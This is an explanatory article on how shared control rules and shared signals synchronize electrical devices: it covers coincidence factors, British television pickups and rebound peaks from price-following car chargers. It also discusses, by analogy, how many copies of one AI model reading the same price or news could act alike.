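# Synchronized device fleets and the risk of many AI copies acting alike

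## Load diversity and what changes when copies share a signal

Load diversity is the variation in when electrical devices draw power. One household's kettle is usually off while the neighbor's is on, so a town's combined demand stays far below what its appliances would draw if they all ran together. A power company can therefore serve the town with much less capacity than the appliances' combined ratings, and power systems have relied on this for more than a century. Load diversity falls when thousands of devices follow the same control rule and react to the same information, as car chargers do when they all wait for the same cheap hour. Artificial intelligence has recently raised a similar question, because one AI model can run as thousands or millions of simultaneous copies, and many of them may read the same price or news item within seconds of each other.

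A *policy* is the rule a device or an AI agent (a program in which an AI model chooses actions) uses to turn what it observes into an action. For example, a refrigerator starts its compressor above one temperature and stops it below another. Devices or agents that run the same policy are *copies*. A *shared signal* is information that all copies receive at about the same time, such as a price, a news item, or the frequency of the grid. Grid frequency is the rate at which the alternating current oscillates, and it is nearly the same everywhere on a connected network.

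### Why a grid can be smaller than the sum of its appliances

*From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) traces load diversity to the law of large numbers. A single refrigerator or motor draws power erratically, but the ups and downs of millions of them come at different times and mostly cancel. The total is smooth, so a grid operator can forecast it without knowing what any one customer is doing. Otherwise, utilities would have to build enough power stations and lines for every device switching on at once.

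This works even when the loads are related. In a heat wave, air conditioners run more all over a city, but their compressors still start and stop at different moments because houses differ in insulation and in how fast they warm up. Bashir and colleagues would call these loads correlated but not synchronized.

Engineers measure the scatter with the *coincidence factor*:

coincidence factor = peak of the combined load ÷ sum of the individual peaks

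Suppose one home peaks at 5 kW at breakfast and another at 5 kW in the evening, and each draws 1 kW while the other peaks. Their combined peak is 6 kW and their individual peaks add up to 10 kW, so the coincidence factor is 6/10, or 0.6. If both peaked in the evening, it would be 1. Planners care about the factor because a street's cable has to carry the combined peak, so two streets with the same sum of individual peaks may need different cables. For residential lines, Bashir and colleagues give a range equivalent to coincidence factors between about 0.33 and 0.71.

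Changing how customers are grouped can substantially change the coincidence factor. Gálvez, Martos Venturini and Mondrzak (2026), in *Coincidence-Maximizing Customer Clustering Using Smart Meter Data*, used data from 27,654 customers in Spain, Australia, Switzerland and Japan. For large random groups, their results imply an average daily factor of about 0.44 in the Spanish and Australian data and 0.52 in the Japanese data. They then grouped customers who tend to peak together and tested the groups on later days that had not been used for the sorting. Compared with random grouping of the same customers and consumption, the factor was higher in all four countries, with the largest increase, 23 to 31 percentage points, in Switzerland.

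Pooling more customers lowers the peak load per connection, but only up to a point. In smart-meter profiles of homes with heat pumps, *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders* (2024) finds an average peak of 3.5 kW per connection on a line with 10 connections and 2.0 kW on one with 250. The ratio of the combined peak to the sum of the separate peaks stops falling at around 100 connections. A plausible reason is that cold weather and evening routines raise demand in all the homes at once, and pooling cannot remove that shared increase.

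In an idealized example, 100,000 car chargers of 7 kW are each on 10% of the time, independently of one another. On average, 10,000 are on and the total load is 70 MW. The standard deviation, which measures how far the load typically strays from its average, is 7 kW × √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.66 MW. A supply of 73 MW would therefore suffice more than 99.99% of the time. If the same chargers all switched on and off together, still on 10% of the time, they would use the same amount of energy over a year but draw 700 MW whenever they were on.

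Actual drivers fall somewhere in between, since many plug in when they get home. But their cars differ in battery size, charging power, and arrival and departure times. Travacca (2026) argues in *ev-flow* that a single representative charging profile therefore cannot describe a whole population of vehicles.

### What a small correlation does to a large population

Between full independence and full unison there is a simple formula, and it applies to chargers and AI agents alike. Let each of N agents take an action with variance s² (the standard deviation squared). Let r be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if their actions are unrelated, 1 if they always move together. The covariance of each pair is then r·s². The variance of the average adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides by N²:

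Var(average) = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The term (1 − r)s²/N shrinks as the population grows, but r·s² does not contain N, so adding agents does not change it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call r·s² a floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, and they use the average correlation over all pairs when the correlation varies between pairs.

One can also ask how many unrelated agents would produce an average exactly as variable. The average of n unrelated agents has variance s²/n, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

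n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

This is the *effective number of independent decision-makers*. As N grows, it rises toward a limit of 1/r. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply the formula to teams of AI agents and credit it to Leslie Kish, who in 1965 gave survey researchers a correction for samples whose members resemble one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly concluded that information sources with related errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources.

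| Correlation r | 100 agents count as | 10,000 agents count as | 1,000,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A million agents with r = 0.01 count as about 100 independent agents, and so do ten thousand. For the 100,000 chargers, the same r raises the standard deviation of the total from 0.66 MW to about 21 MW. Yet it would take about 40,000 independent observations of a pair of chargers to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Tests of one or a few devices are therefore a poor guide to what the whole fleet will do.

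The effective number describes the size of the variation but not its shape, which matters for rare events. Suppose the chargers are independent on 99% of occasions, and on the remaining 1% a common trigger puts them all in the same state, which is "on" one time in ten. The correlation between any two is again exactly 0.01, and the standard deviation of the total is again 21 MW. But this fleet stays close to 70 MW almost always and jumps to 700 MW on one occasion in a thousand. An engineer who knew only r could not distinguish it from a fleet with the same r that drifts gently between 30 and 110 MW and never comes near 700.

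### Same policy, same signal, same clock

Devices can share a policy without acting in unison. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) simulates a large population of thermostat-controlled devices with differing characteristics. At constant temperature, the devices settle into a state where each one's condition is unrelated to the others' and total power is almost steady. When the operator raises every temperature setting from 20 to 21 °C at the same moment, the devices synchronize, and total demand swings widely for several hours.

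Switching devices off for a while can also synchronize them. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) simulates a population of cooling devices that draws a steady 60 MW. When the devices are switched back on after ten minutes off, they draw more than 100 MW, because many rooms have warmed past their upper temperature limit and more units start than were running before. Engineers call this cold load pickup.

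In these cases, the devices share a signal as well as a policy. A shared signal makes their behavior correlated even when each device still acts partly at random. Suppose that on half of all evenings a low price gives each charger a 15% chance of being on, and on the other half a high price gives it a 5% chance, with each charger deciding separately. The average is still 10%, but the total load moves between 105 MW and 35 MW. The correlation between two chargers is the variance of the shared chance divided by the variance of one charger's state, 0.0025/0.09, or about 0.028, so the whole fleet counts as at most 36 independent chargers. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) argues that designers of smart appliances overlook this effect. Each appliance responds to the same signal, a price or the grid frequency, and has negligible influence alone,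 but the simultaneous reactions can leave the grid less stable than before.

A clock can also act as a shared signal, with no message from anyone. S&P Global (2022) describes thousands of smart thermostats in one city turning up electric heating at about the same time, before people wake, though nobody planned it. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) simulates a neighborhood in winter and finds that the local transformer is loaded to 137.6% of its rating when every electric car starts charging at 18:00. When the cars start at random times, the load is 78.5%, which is within limits.

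The remedy depends on whether agents act alike because they share a model or because they share an environment. Ross and colleagues split the part of each agent's behavior that does not respond to the true state of affairs into three components: one shared by all agents using the same model, one shared by all agents because they are in the same environment, and one unique to the agent. Suppose these account for 20%, 10% and 70% of the variance. The correlation is then 0.3 between two agents with the same model and 0.1 between two agents with different models. A large population on one model is therefore equivalent to about three independent agents, and a large population spread over a great many models to nearly ten. Going beyond ten would require changing what the agents see, or when they see it.

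The synchronization a control scheme causes in the field is harder to predict than the simulations suggest. *Synchronization and Rebound Effects in Residential Loads* (2024) examined water heaters and heating and cooling systems in a neighborhood of Atlanta, Georgia. It found synchronization among the water heaters, especially the heavily used ones, but none among the heating and cooling systems.

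### Fixed and responsive signals

A *fixed signal* ignores the behavior it causes. If a utility publishes its night rates a year ahead, the midnight price stays the same however many cars charge at midnight. A *responsive signal* changes with the behavior, as a market price does when buyers crowd in. (Engineers speak of open loop and closed loop.)

The same devices can look dangerous or harmless depending on whether a modeler assumes that prices are set in advance or react to demand. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) simulates homes with batteries that charge when electricity is cheap. With prices set in advance, the coincidence factor of the power that homes draw from the grid rises by about two thirds. When prices react to the charging, the coincidence factor falls slightly, because heavy charging in the cheapest hour raises that hour's price and some batteries charge at other times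 instead.

Feedback does not always stabilize a fleet. Under transactive control, appliances bid for power in a local market, so they help set the price they respond to. In the simulations of *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017), such loads could still synchronize and keep demand oscillating. The contributing conditions included sharp changes in the broadcast price, bids that were too similar, and a line limit so low that the loads reached it repeatedly. A responsive signal also complicates the variance formula, which describes a single moment and takes r as given. When agents affect the signal they all read, their common error at one moment becomes part of the information they share later, and r can change over time.

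### Copies of one AI model

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. This risks making their errors coincide, whereas independent errors would partly cancel out.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case. They have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Their operators often give them much the same instructions and connect them to the same sources of news and prices. In the terms used for devices, the copies share a policy and often a signal.

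Copies can answer the same question differently because language models usually pick their words partly at random. But like the separate chance of each charger in the price example, this randomness only scatters individual answers around a tendency that all copies share, and a change in the common input moves that tendency for all of them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings by one model carry as much information as one or two independent ratings. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that even nine different models, from seven model families, counted as 2.18 independent judges. Both numbers come from laboratory grading and classification tasks. Among copies that trade or schedule, r could be higher or lower, and it may well change with the day's signal.

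## Television pickup and how Britain's grid operator forecasts it

When a popular broadcast in Britain reaches a break, many viewers get up and switch something on, and electricity demand jumps within minutes. Grid engineers call this a television pickup. The viewers share only the broadcast, and they act at the same time without any software or agreement. Pickups therefore give a baseline for device fleets and AI copies, because they show how far a shared signal alone can synchronize people who each follow their own habits.

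The National Energy System Operator (NESO) has to absorb these jumps. It balances supply and demand in Great Britain second by second. Until 2024 it belonged to National Grid and was called National Grid ESO, so some older figures below appear under those names.

### From the whistle to the kettle

Demand usually falls before a television pickup. Current±, an energy news site, reported that during the 2024 European Championship final between England and Spain, national demand began to drop before the 8 pm kick-off and reached its low of 23,520 MW at the 90th minute. Presumably people watching football put off cooking and laundry, so part of a pickup is ordinary activity resuming. Something similar happened without television during the 2020 lockdowns, when people went outside at 8 pm on Thursdays to applaud health workers. According to NESO, demand rose by 800 MW on one of those evenings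 as they went back indoors.

At half-time, viewers boil kettles, open fridges and flush toilets. Kettles add the most to electricity demand. National Grid (2016) equated 1,100 MW with 440,000 kettles or 73 million fridge doors opening, which works out at 2.5 kW per kettle and 15 W per fridge door.

The size of the jump also depends on how close together people switch on their kettles. Suppose a million people each boil a 2.5 kW kettle for three minutes. If they all start together, they add 2,500 MW of demand. If their starts are spread evenly over 15 minutes, only about 200,000 kettles are on at any moment and they add 500 MW, although the total energy used is the same.

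When demand rises faster than generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning turbines and generators. They slow down, and the grid frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz:

rate of fall (Hz per second) = 50 × shortfall ÷ (2 × energy stored in the rotating machines)

If a pickup of 1,000 MW built evenly over three minutes and the machines stored 120,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency would drop below 49.8 Hz after about 19 seconds without any response. Demand would have risen by only about 100 MW by then. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026), a regular industry briefing, gives 49.8 Hz as the lower limit of the operational range. The operator therefore cannot wait for a pickup to appear and then start a power station. Energy Connects' *England’s World Cup Opener Is Set to Cause Power Spike* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to speed, since even the largest pickup was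 a small fraction of national consumption.

Batteries can respond first, because their electronics change output in less than a second. Pumped storage stations are nearly as quick. They pump water uphill when power is plentiful and release it through turbines when it is scarce. The largest, Dinorwig in Wales, can go from standby to about 1,320 MW in roughly 12 seconds. Gas-fired power stations take much longer to start, so any needed at half-time must already be running. The operator buys the extra output through the balancing mechanism, a market in which it pays generators and batteries to change their output at short notice. When the kettles switch off a few minutes later, the operator has to reduce generation again.

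### How large pickups have been

The record pickup was in July 1990, when demand rose by 2,800 MW after England lost a World Cup semi-final to West Germany on penalties. If kettles accounted for all of it, about 1.1 million were on at once, or one for every twenty British households. The great majority of households therefore did not respond at the same moment, whereas almost all the devices in an identical fleet could if they were set to respond to the same trigger.

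The table lists pickups from some of the best-documented football matches.

| Match | Half-time | Later in the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1966, England v West Germany | 800 MW | 600 MW after the last goal |
| 1990, England v West Germany | not given | 2,800 MW after penalties |
| 2021, England v Germany | 1,000 MW | 1,600 MW after full-time |
| 2021, England v Denmark | 1,400 MW | 1,300 MW after 90 minutes |
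| 2022, England v France | 914 MW | not given |
| 2024, England v Spain | 1,300 MW | 510 MW over half an hour |
| 2025, England v Spain (women) | 400 MW | 150 MW after the winning penalty |
| 2026, England v Argentina | 800 MW | 500 MW at full-time |
| 2026, England v France | under 100 MW | 100 MW at full-time |
| 2026, Spain v Argentina | 800 MW | 400 MW at full-time, then 200 MW and 0 in extra time |

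Published figures for past pickups are sometimes inconsistent. For the 2018 World Cup, NESO (2026) gives 1,400 MW for England's win over Colombia on penalties, while the news site nen.press gives the same figure for the semi-final against Croatia. For the royal wedding of 2011, one of the operator's lists has 1,600 MW and another has 760 MW "for the famous balcony greeting", but the two numbers may describe different moments of the day. The size of a pickup depends on the low point and peak used to calculate it, so small differences between years mean little.

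Before the 2026 World Cup, NESO announced that it expected a pickup of about 600 MW in each England and Scotland group game, and up to 800 MW when England played Croatia. In the same announcement, it forecast a rise of no more than 200 MW for Scotland's late-night games, which seems inconsistent with 600 MW for every game.

NESO later published measurements for five knockout matches, which show how much pickups vary within one tournament but do not directly test the group-stage forecasts. NESO measured 800 MW at half-time when England played Argentina in the semi-final and less than 100 MW when England played France for third place. The final, between Spain and Argentina, also produced 800 MW, so a large pickup does not require a British team. For England's first two knockout matches, NESO reported two pairs of pickups, one of 1,075 and 1,460 MW and the other of 388 and 50 MW. The larger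 pair probably belongs to the early-evening match against DR Congo, and the smaller to the match against Mexico, played in the middle of the night in Britain.

### Estimating the size and the moment

The television schedule tells forecasters roughly when a pickup will come. Its size is harder to estimate. As a first approximation:

pickup = households watching × share that switch something on in the same few minutes × power each one adds

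In experiments in the early 1980s, researchers used electricity data to estimate how many viewers left their sets during breaks, and found that a larger fraction left after more popular programmes. A pickup can therefore grow faster than its audience. If 5% of 10 million households put a kettle on, demand rises by 1,250 MW. If the audience doubles and the share putting a kettle on rises to 6%, the pickup is 3,000 MW, 2.4 times as large.

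Academic work on television pickup goes back at least to *Television peaks in electricity demand* (Bunn and Seigal, 1983), published when the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board still ran the system. The Board had to decide how much standby generation to schedule, which costs money even if the expected surge doesn't come. Researchers at the time predicted the jump in demand by fitting regressions to measured television audiences.

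The operator says it bases its forecasts on the weather and on how people are likely to behave. Forecasters start with past events and adjust for the importance of the match and the time of day. A late kick-off can reduce the audience. An early-evening finish may coincide with the start of cooking, which makes it hard to tell how much of a rise in demand the football caused. The channel can matter too. According to nen.press, the control center thought advertisements on ITV, a commercial broadcaster, had added to the change in demand at half-time in England's 2021 semi-final against Denmark.

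Forecasts before that match suggested a half-time pickup of about 1,200 MW, but the actual pickup was 1,400 MW, about 17% more. A week earlier, National Grid ESO had forecast a half-time pickup against Germany equivalent to 500,000 kettles, or about 900 MW at the conversion it used that week, and the actual pickup was around 1,000 MW. Current± (2022) reported that the 914 MW pickup at half-time against France also exceeded the operator's forecast.

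Forecasts have also been too high. After the Denmark match, National Grid ESO raised its half-time forecast for the final against Italy to as much as 2,000 MW in *It's coming ohm*, but the recorded pickup was about 1,800 MW. Four matches are too few to establish a bias, but the error was between 100 and 200 MW where both figures are available. The operator had to balance that amount at short notice, and it is much smaller than the pickups.

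### Extra time and penalties

Half-time comes about 45 minutes after kick-off, plus a few minutes for stoppages. The end of a knockout match is much less certain. If the score is level after 90 minutes, the teams play two more periods of 15 minutes, and if it is still level they take penalties. A last-minute goal can therefore delay the final whistle by half an hour or more, or bring it forward by as much.

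The operator needs generation ready for each time a match could end. A pumped storage station that uses water at full-time has less left for the end of extra time, and a gas station kept running for an ending that does not come burns fuel for little benefit. The operator also has to judge how viewers will divide their trips to the kitchen among the breaks. During the 2020 European Championship final (played in 2021), demand rose sharply after 90 minutes, as viewers used the short gap before extra time. The 2024 final ended in normal time, and Current± reported a gradual increase of only 510 MW over about half an hour.

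A tense ending can keep viewers in their seats until they all get up at once, as happened in 1990. In 2016, National Grid therefore forecast a pickup of 2,000 MW for a final involving a British or Irish team that went to penalties, almost twice its forecast for half-time in England's group match against Wales. Some recent long matches have ended with little or no pickup. In the 2026 final, successive pickups shrank from 800 MW at half-time to nothing at the end of extra time. Likely reasons are that people who had made tea earlier did not need another cup and that it was getting late. England's win on penalties in the 2025 women's final added only 150 MW.

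### What streaming has changed

Gavin Brown, then acting head of the national control room, said in National Grid ESO's 2021 announcement that pickups had changed because people now watch over the internet, by satellite and on demand, so "there isn't one single 'end time' anymore". On-demand viewing has affected pickups from drama more than those from sport. In 2001, an *EastEnders* episode that revealed who had shot one of the soap opera's characters produced a pickup of 2,290 MW. The later entries in the same list are a royal wedding, a rugby final and a football match, all of them live events.

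Streaming spreads out viewing less when the program is a live match, because viewers still want to see the goals as they happen. When England played DR Congo in July 2026, traffic from the BBC's streaming service on one mobile network rose 380% compared with a typical weekday, according to Telecompaper's *O2 UK sets new mobile traffic record during England World Cup match*. Streams usually run some seconds behind the broadcast, and delays differ between services, so viewers switch on their kettles at slightly different times. People watching on a phone during their commute don't add to the pickup, because they can't use a kettle.

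No football pickup in the table since 1990 has come near 2,800 MW, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The matches differ in importance and kick-off time, and the decline has not been steady, with a pickup of 1,600 MW after England beat Germany in 2021. More efficient televisions are unlikely to be the cause, because they reduce the power people use while watching but not the energy needed to boil water.

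### Why the operator can plan for it

A television pickup is a large, synchronized rise in electricity demand that is rarely a surprise. Broadcasters publish their schedules weeks ahead, engineers watch the broadcast live, and decades of measurements give them a range for how large the rise could be. Rising demand doesn't change the timing of the broadcast, and one household switching on its kettle gives its neighbors no reason to do the same, so the rise doesn't amplify itself.

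The operator can therefore arrange most of the response in advance. NESO lists special events, weather and uncertainty about demand among the factors that determine how much reserve it holds, meaning generation, storage or flexible demand that can act at short notice. If forecasters expect a pickup of 1,200 MW and 1,400 MW arrives, the operator has to cover only the extra 200 MW unexpectedly. The same approach would work for AI agents only where someone outside the fleet knows the trigger in advance.

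Forecasting a pickup does not guarantee enough capacity to meet it. On 23 June 2026, during a heatwave, changes in trading over the undersea cables to Europe turned an expected net import into a net export, and NESO reported that frequency fell below 49.8 Hz. If a large pickup had come at that moment, the control room would have been short of power stations to call on, even with a perfect forecast.

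Unexplained power movements of similar size are more troublesome. At 19:00 on 12 June 2026, national demand rose by about 2,000 MW in roughly five minutes, more than in any of the five World Cup matches described above. NESO did not give a cause. The control room called on all its additional machines and batteries and started 1,000 MW of smaller units. NESO had also seen a growing number of unexpected power movements that pushed frequency outside its operational range. While it looked for the cause, it increased its purchases of a fast-acting frequency service by about 200 to 400 MW.

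## Car chargers and home controllers that follow one electricity price

An electric car parked overnight usually needs less than an hour of charging, so if its owner pays an hourly electricity price, a smart charger can wait for the cheapest hour. Controllers for home batteries and water heaters can do much the same. Unlike football viewers, who share a broadcast but otherwise follow their own habits, these controllers share both a signal and a rule for reacting to it. When they all move their use to the same cheap period, they can create a new demand peak, which engineers call a *rebound peak*. Its severity depends largely on whether, and how quickly, the price changes as the devices shift their use.

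### Why every controller picks the same hour

Suppose a country uses 30 GW in one hour of the night and 34 GW in the next, not counting car charging. Its 1.2 million electric cars need 5 kWh each during those two hours, or 6 GWh in total. Power is cheaper in the first hour because demand is lower. One car draws too little to affect the price, so each car's controller saves money by choosing the first hour. All the charging therefore happens in that hour and raises demand to 36 GW, which is now higher than the 34 GW in the second hour.

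In *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) simulated this with home batteries. Each household had its own pattern of electricity use, but all had the same battery and the same controller, which bought power whenever the price fell below a threshold that rose as the battery emptied. For a single home with a 40 kWh battery, the controller cut the average cost of electricity to less than a quarter. But across many homes, purchases synchronized and total demand showed extreme peaks.

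Peaks in demand can be very large when each consumer acts rarely and can wait a long time. In *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (2013), a million simulated consumers each used power about once in a thousand time steps and waited for a low price to do it. Demand sometimes exceeded 100 times its average, so roughly a tenth of them acted at once. Prices were at their lowest only 0.14% of the time, but 16% of all consumption happened then. Few real appliances can wait that long, so the simulation is better evidence of the mechanism than of the likely size of a peak.

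### The same two hours with different prices

The outcome in the two-hour example changes with the kind of price the cars follow.

| What the cars follow | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| No car charging | 30 GW | 34 GW |
| Fixed prices | 36 GW | 34 GW |
| Prices that respond at once | 35 GW | 35 GW |
| Yesterday's prices, odd days | 36 GW | 34 GW |
| Yesterday's prices, even days | 30 GW | 40 GW |

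With fixed prices, the first hour stays cheaper on paper however many cars use it, so the 36 GW peak returns every night.

If prices respond at once, charging in the first hour makes that hour more expensive. Charging shifts to the first hour only until both hours cost the same, with 5 GWh of charging in the first hour and 1 GWh in the second. Demand is then 35 GW in both hours, and no driver could save money by switching.

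If prices respond to demand but the controllers have only the previous day's prices, the whole fleet changes hours every night. On the first night all the cars charge in the first hour, which makes it the more expensive of the two. On the second night they all charge in the second hour, where demand reaches 40 GW. That makes the second hour more expensive, so on the third night they all return to the first. Every other night, the peak is higher than the 37 GW that would result if drivers ignored the price and split evenly between the two hours.

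Identical devices have a further problem even when prices take the fleet into account. At 35 GW in each hour the two prices are equal, so they give the cars no reason to split, with five-sixths charging in the first hour and the rest in the second. *The overlooked price feedback* describes what can happen when identical home batteries face prices that retailers announce a day ahead. If one hour is slightly cheaper, all the batteries charge then. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the charging moves to another. Differences between batteries can prevent this switching, because retailers can then predict how much charging each price will cause. A contract that lets the retailer control the batteries and divide the charging between the hours also works. Copies of one AI model reading the same price would face the same difficulty, because the best outcome requires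 some of them to act differently from the others and the price gives none of them a reason to.

### How much responsive prices reduce the peak

Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of how price-following chargers affect local grids. Of these, 38 are simulations, and 34 of those treat prices as fixed. Almost all the studies found a new peak, and most found that the peak at least doubled.

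Charging lost load diversity in two of the fixed-price simulations. In a model of South Australia by Wu and colleagues (2025), a fleet of 1,000 cars peaked at 871 kW under a flat tariff and at 3,688 kW when timers started charging as the cheap period began, around 1 a.m. In a model by Brockmann, Kohn and Marinelli (2025), based on about 28,000 home charging sessions in Norway, the coincidence factor for 100 cars was 0.20 under a flat price and 0.31 when chargers chose the cheapest hours of each session. It reached 0.54 when drivers also plugged in only on the cheapest nights, and adding more cars then barely increased diversity.

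Hirth then simulated 100 single-family homes connected to one transformer, using German data for 2025. Up to 50 of the homes have a car that charges from the grid, and sometimes sells power back, to minimize the household's bill. Each car has a 60 kWh battery and an 11 kW charger. To link this neighborhood to the national market, Hirth assumed there were 190,000 identical neighborhoods. At 50% adoption, 9.5 million cars follow the price.

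The price in each hour is

p = a·R³ + ε

where R is the national demand left after subtracting wind and solar power, including whatever the cars and other storage draw or supply. The constant a is 0.0018 euros per MWh for R in GW, and ε is the part of the historical price that R does not explain. Because of the cube, each additional gigawatt raises the price more than the last. If the 30 and 34 GW of the two-hour example are values of R and ε is zero, the prices before any charging are €49 and €71 per MWh. With all the cars in the first hour they become €84 and €71, and with demand equal in both hours they are both €77.

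The main result is that at 50% adoption, the import peak rises by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with responsive ones. The import peak is the neighborhood's average draw from the grid during the 1% of hours when it draws the most. Both increases are adjusted for the 18% more electricity that the neighborhood uses because of the cars. A transformer has to carry the unadjusted load. Based on these figures, that load grows from 143 kW to about 600 kW with fixed prices and about 180 kW with responsive ones.

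With fixed prices, the new peak appears once 5 to 10% of homes have a price-following car, and it comes on winter nights instead of evenings. With responsive prices, the adjusted peak stays below its original level until about 35% of homes have one. Responsive prices spread charging over more hours. They also make it less profitable to buy power and sell it back, so the cars' schedules depend more on when their owners drive. Much of the 260% rise comes from cars that buy extra power to resell. When the cars can only charge, the peak rises by 119% with fixed prices and falls by 6% with responsive ones.

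*The overlooked price feedback* reports a similar contrast for home batteries. When half of households own one, the import peak is 83% higher with fixed prices and 6% lower with responsive prices.

### What the result depends on

The car model assumes that each household knows all prices and its own driving for the month ahead. This assumption matters little. With responsive prices, the import peak rises by 3% if households look only one day ahead, compared with 5% if they look a month ahead.

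The assumption that retailers anticipate the charging matters more. Under real-time pricing, households usually learn the next day's prices from an auction that has already closed, so their charging cannot change those prices. The prices can reflect the charging only if retailers expected it and bid for more power in the cheap hours. Retailers have a reason to do so, because a retailer that buys too little must cover the shortfall later, often at a higher price. Traders who notice the pattern can also profit from it, and their bids move the auction price in the same direction.

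Hirth assumes that retailers predict the response correctly and calculates the balanced outcome directly. The model therefore shows what the balance would look like, but it cannot show whether a real market would reach it. Anecdotal evidence suggests that retailers do not yet anticipate such charging, as Hirth acknowledges. (Hirth also runs a consultancy for the electricity sector, though no client commissioned or funded the study.)

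Large peaks return when ownership is concentrated in certain places, because the price responds to the whole national fleet but a transformer has to supply the cars on its own streets. When half the homes in a neighborhood have a price-following car, the import peak with responsive prices rises by 42% if half of the country's neighborhoods are like it, and by 78% if only a quarter are.

Hirth also names high charging power as a risk, but the model only weakly supports this when prices respond. Doubling the power to 22 kW produces a rise of 8%, compared with 549% under fixed prices. Fast chargers are therefore mainly a concern where the local cars are too few, on a national scale, to affect the price.

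More wind and solar power could weaken the feedback, because it makes low-price hours more frequent and extra demand raises the price less in those hours. In a scenario for 2035, the import peak rises by 43% even with responsive prices. Three of the four earlier simulations with responsive prices also found new peaks under some conditions. In one of them, by Verzijlbergh, de Vries and Lukszo (2014), the peak on a Dutch cable rose by 47% with 15 GW of wind power in the system, but there was no new peak with 2 GW. Uncontrolled charging alone raised the peak by 35%. Across Hirth's variations, the change in the import peak with responsive prices ranged from a 12% decrease to a 78% increase, with a median increase of about 5%. Responsive prices therefore seem likely to make rebound peaks much smaller, but not to remove them everywhere.

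### What field studies found

The review by Hirth includes six studies that used field experiments or metered data, and five of them found new peaks. In Alberta, Bailey and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with 202 car owners. Some received 3.5 cents per kWh for charging at home at night or around midday. The researchers then put the cars into groups of ten and calculated the load each group would put on a shared transformer. With the reward, overloads during the rewarded hours rose by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled. The experiment also tried managing the charging centrally, which halved the overloads.

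Van Montfoort and colleagues (2026) found the same effect at the end of an expensive period in a Dutch trial with 600 households. They tested a network fee on power use above 5 kW between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. Households moved their car charging to after 2 a.m., and for groups of ten homes the new overloads outweighed the relief in the evening. When the fee applied all day, it had no effect on the groups' combined load.

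Samende and colleagues (2025) placed charging records from 96 British households in simulated local networks. A new peak formed around 1 a.m. once about 20% of homes had an electric car, and it exceeded the evening peak once more than 30% did. *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders* found winter peaks between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. on lines in Flanders with high-power car charging, and attributed them to the night tariff.

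These four studies, all of tariffs with fixed hours, show that a fixed signal can synchronize real chargers, which fits the fixed-price simulations. They do not test what happens when millions of cars influence the price they follow. The fifth study to find new peaks, by Brylle, Andersen and Madsen (2026), comes closer to testing this because it used metered data from Danish customers with hourly market prices. It found that 76% of overloads occurred in the cheap hours of the night, but those customers also paid a network charge with fixed hours, so the market price may not have been the only cause.

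The exception was an experiment with public chargers in Utrecht by Brinkel and colleagues (2023). The chargers followed market prices plus a network charge that depended on the load on the local transformer. The share of time that transformers were congested fell from 1.6% to 1.3%. Unlike a national price, this signal contained information about the equipment at risk. The experiment also limited charging in the cheapest periods to avoid a delayed peak, so the price alone may not explain the improvement.

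Home batteries have also produced a rebound peak in the field. *The overlooked price feedback* lists one field experiment by Lopez Garcia and colleagues (2026) with 708 installations in low-income British homes. The tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m., and average imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed.

### When the price reacts too late

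The two-hour example, in which cars followed yesterday's prices, is an extreme case of delayed feedback. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, worked out when such swings die away. In their model, a grid operator does not know how consumers will react to a price. It assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one, and it sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level:

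λ(t + 1) = c′(D(λ(t)))

Here λ(t) is the price in period t, D(λ) is the amount consumers use at that price, and c′ is the cost of one more unit. If the price is too high, consumers use less. The operator responds to the lower demand by setting the next price too low. Consumers then use more, and the cycle repeats.

Whether the swings shrink depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which consumption changes when the price changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same measure for production. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 0.3 and supply one of 0.5. If the price is 10% too high, consumers use about 3% less. Producers supply 3% less when the price is about 6% too low, so that becomes the next price. The price after that is about 3.6% too high, and the errors keep shrinking. With a demand elasticity of 0.6, the errors would grow instead, from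 10% too high to 12% too low to 14.4% too high.

In words, the market is stable if demand is less sensitive to price than supply is, at every price. In symbols, with ε_D and ε_S for the two elasticities,

θ* = the largest value of |ε_D(λ) / ε_S(λ)| over all prices λ, and θ* < 1

The condition guarantees stability, but a market that doesn't meet it can also be stable. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example in which the ratio reaches 2 and the market still settles, because part of the demand doesn't respond to the price.

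A stable market can still be volatile because random disturbances keep pushing the price away from equilibrium. Roozbehani and colleagues derive a limit on this volatility that is proportional to 1/(1 − θ*), so raising θ* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the limit five times as high.

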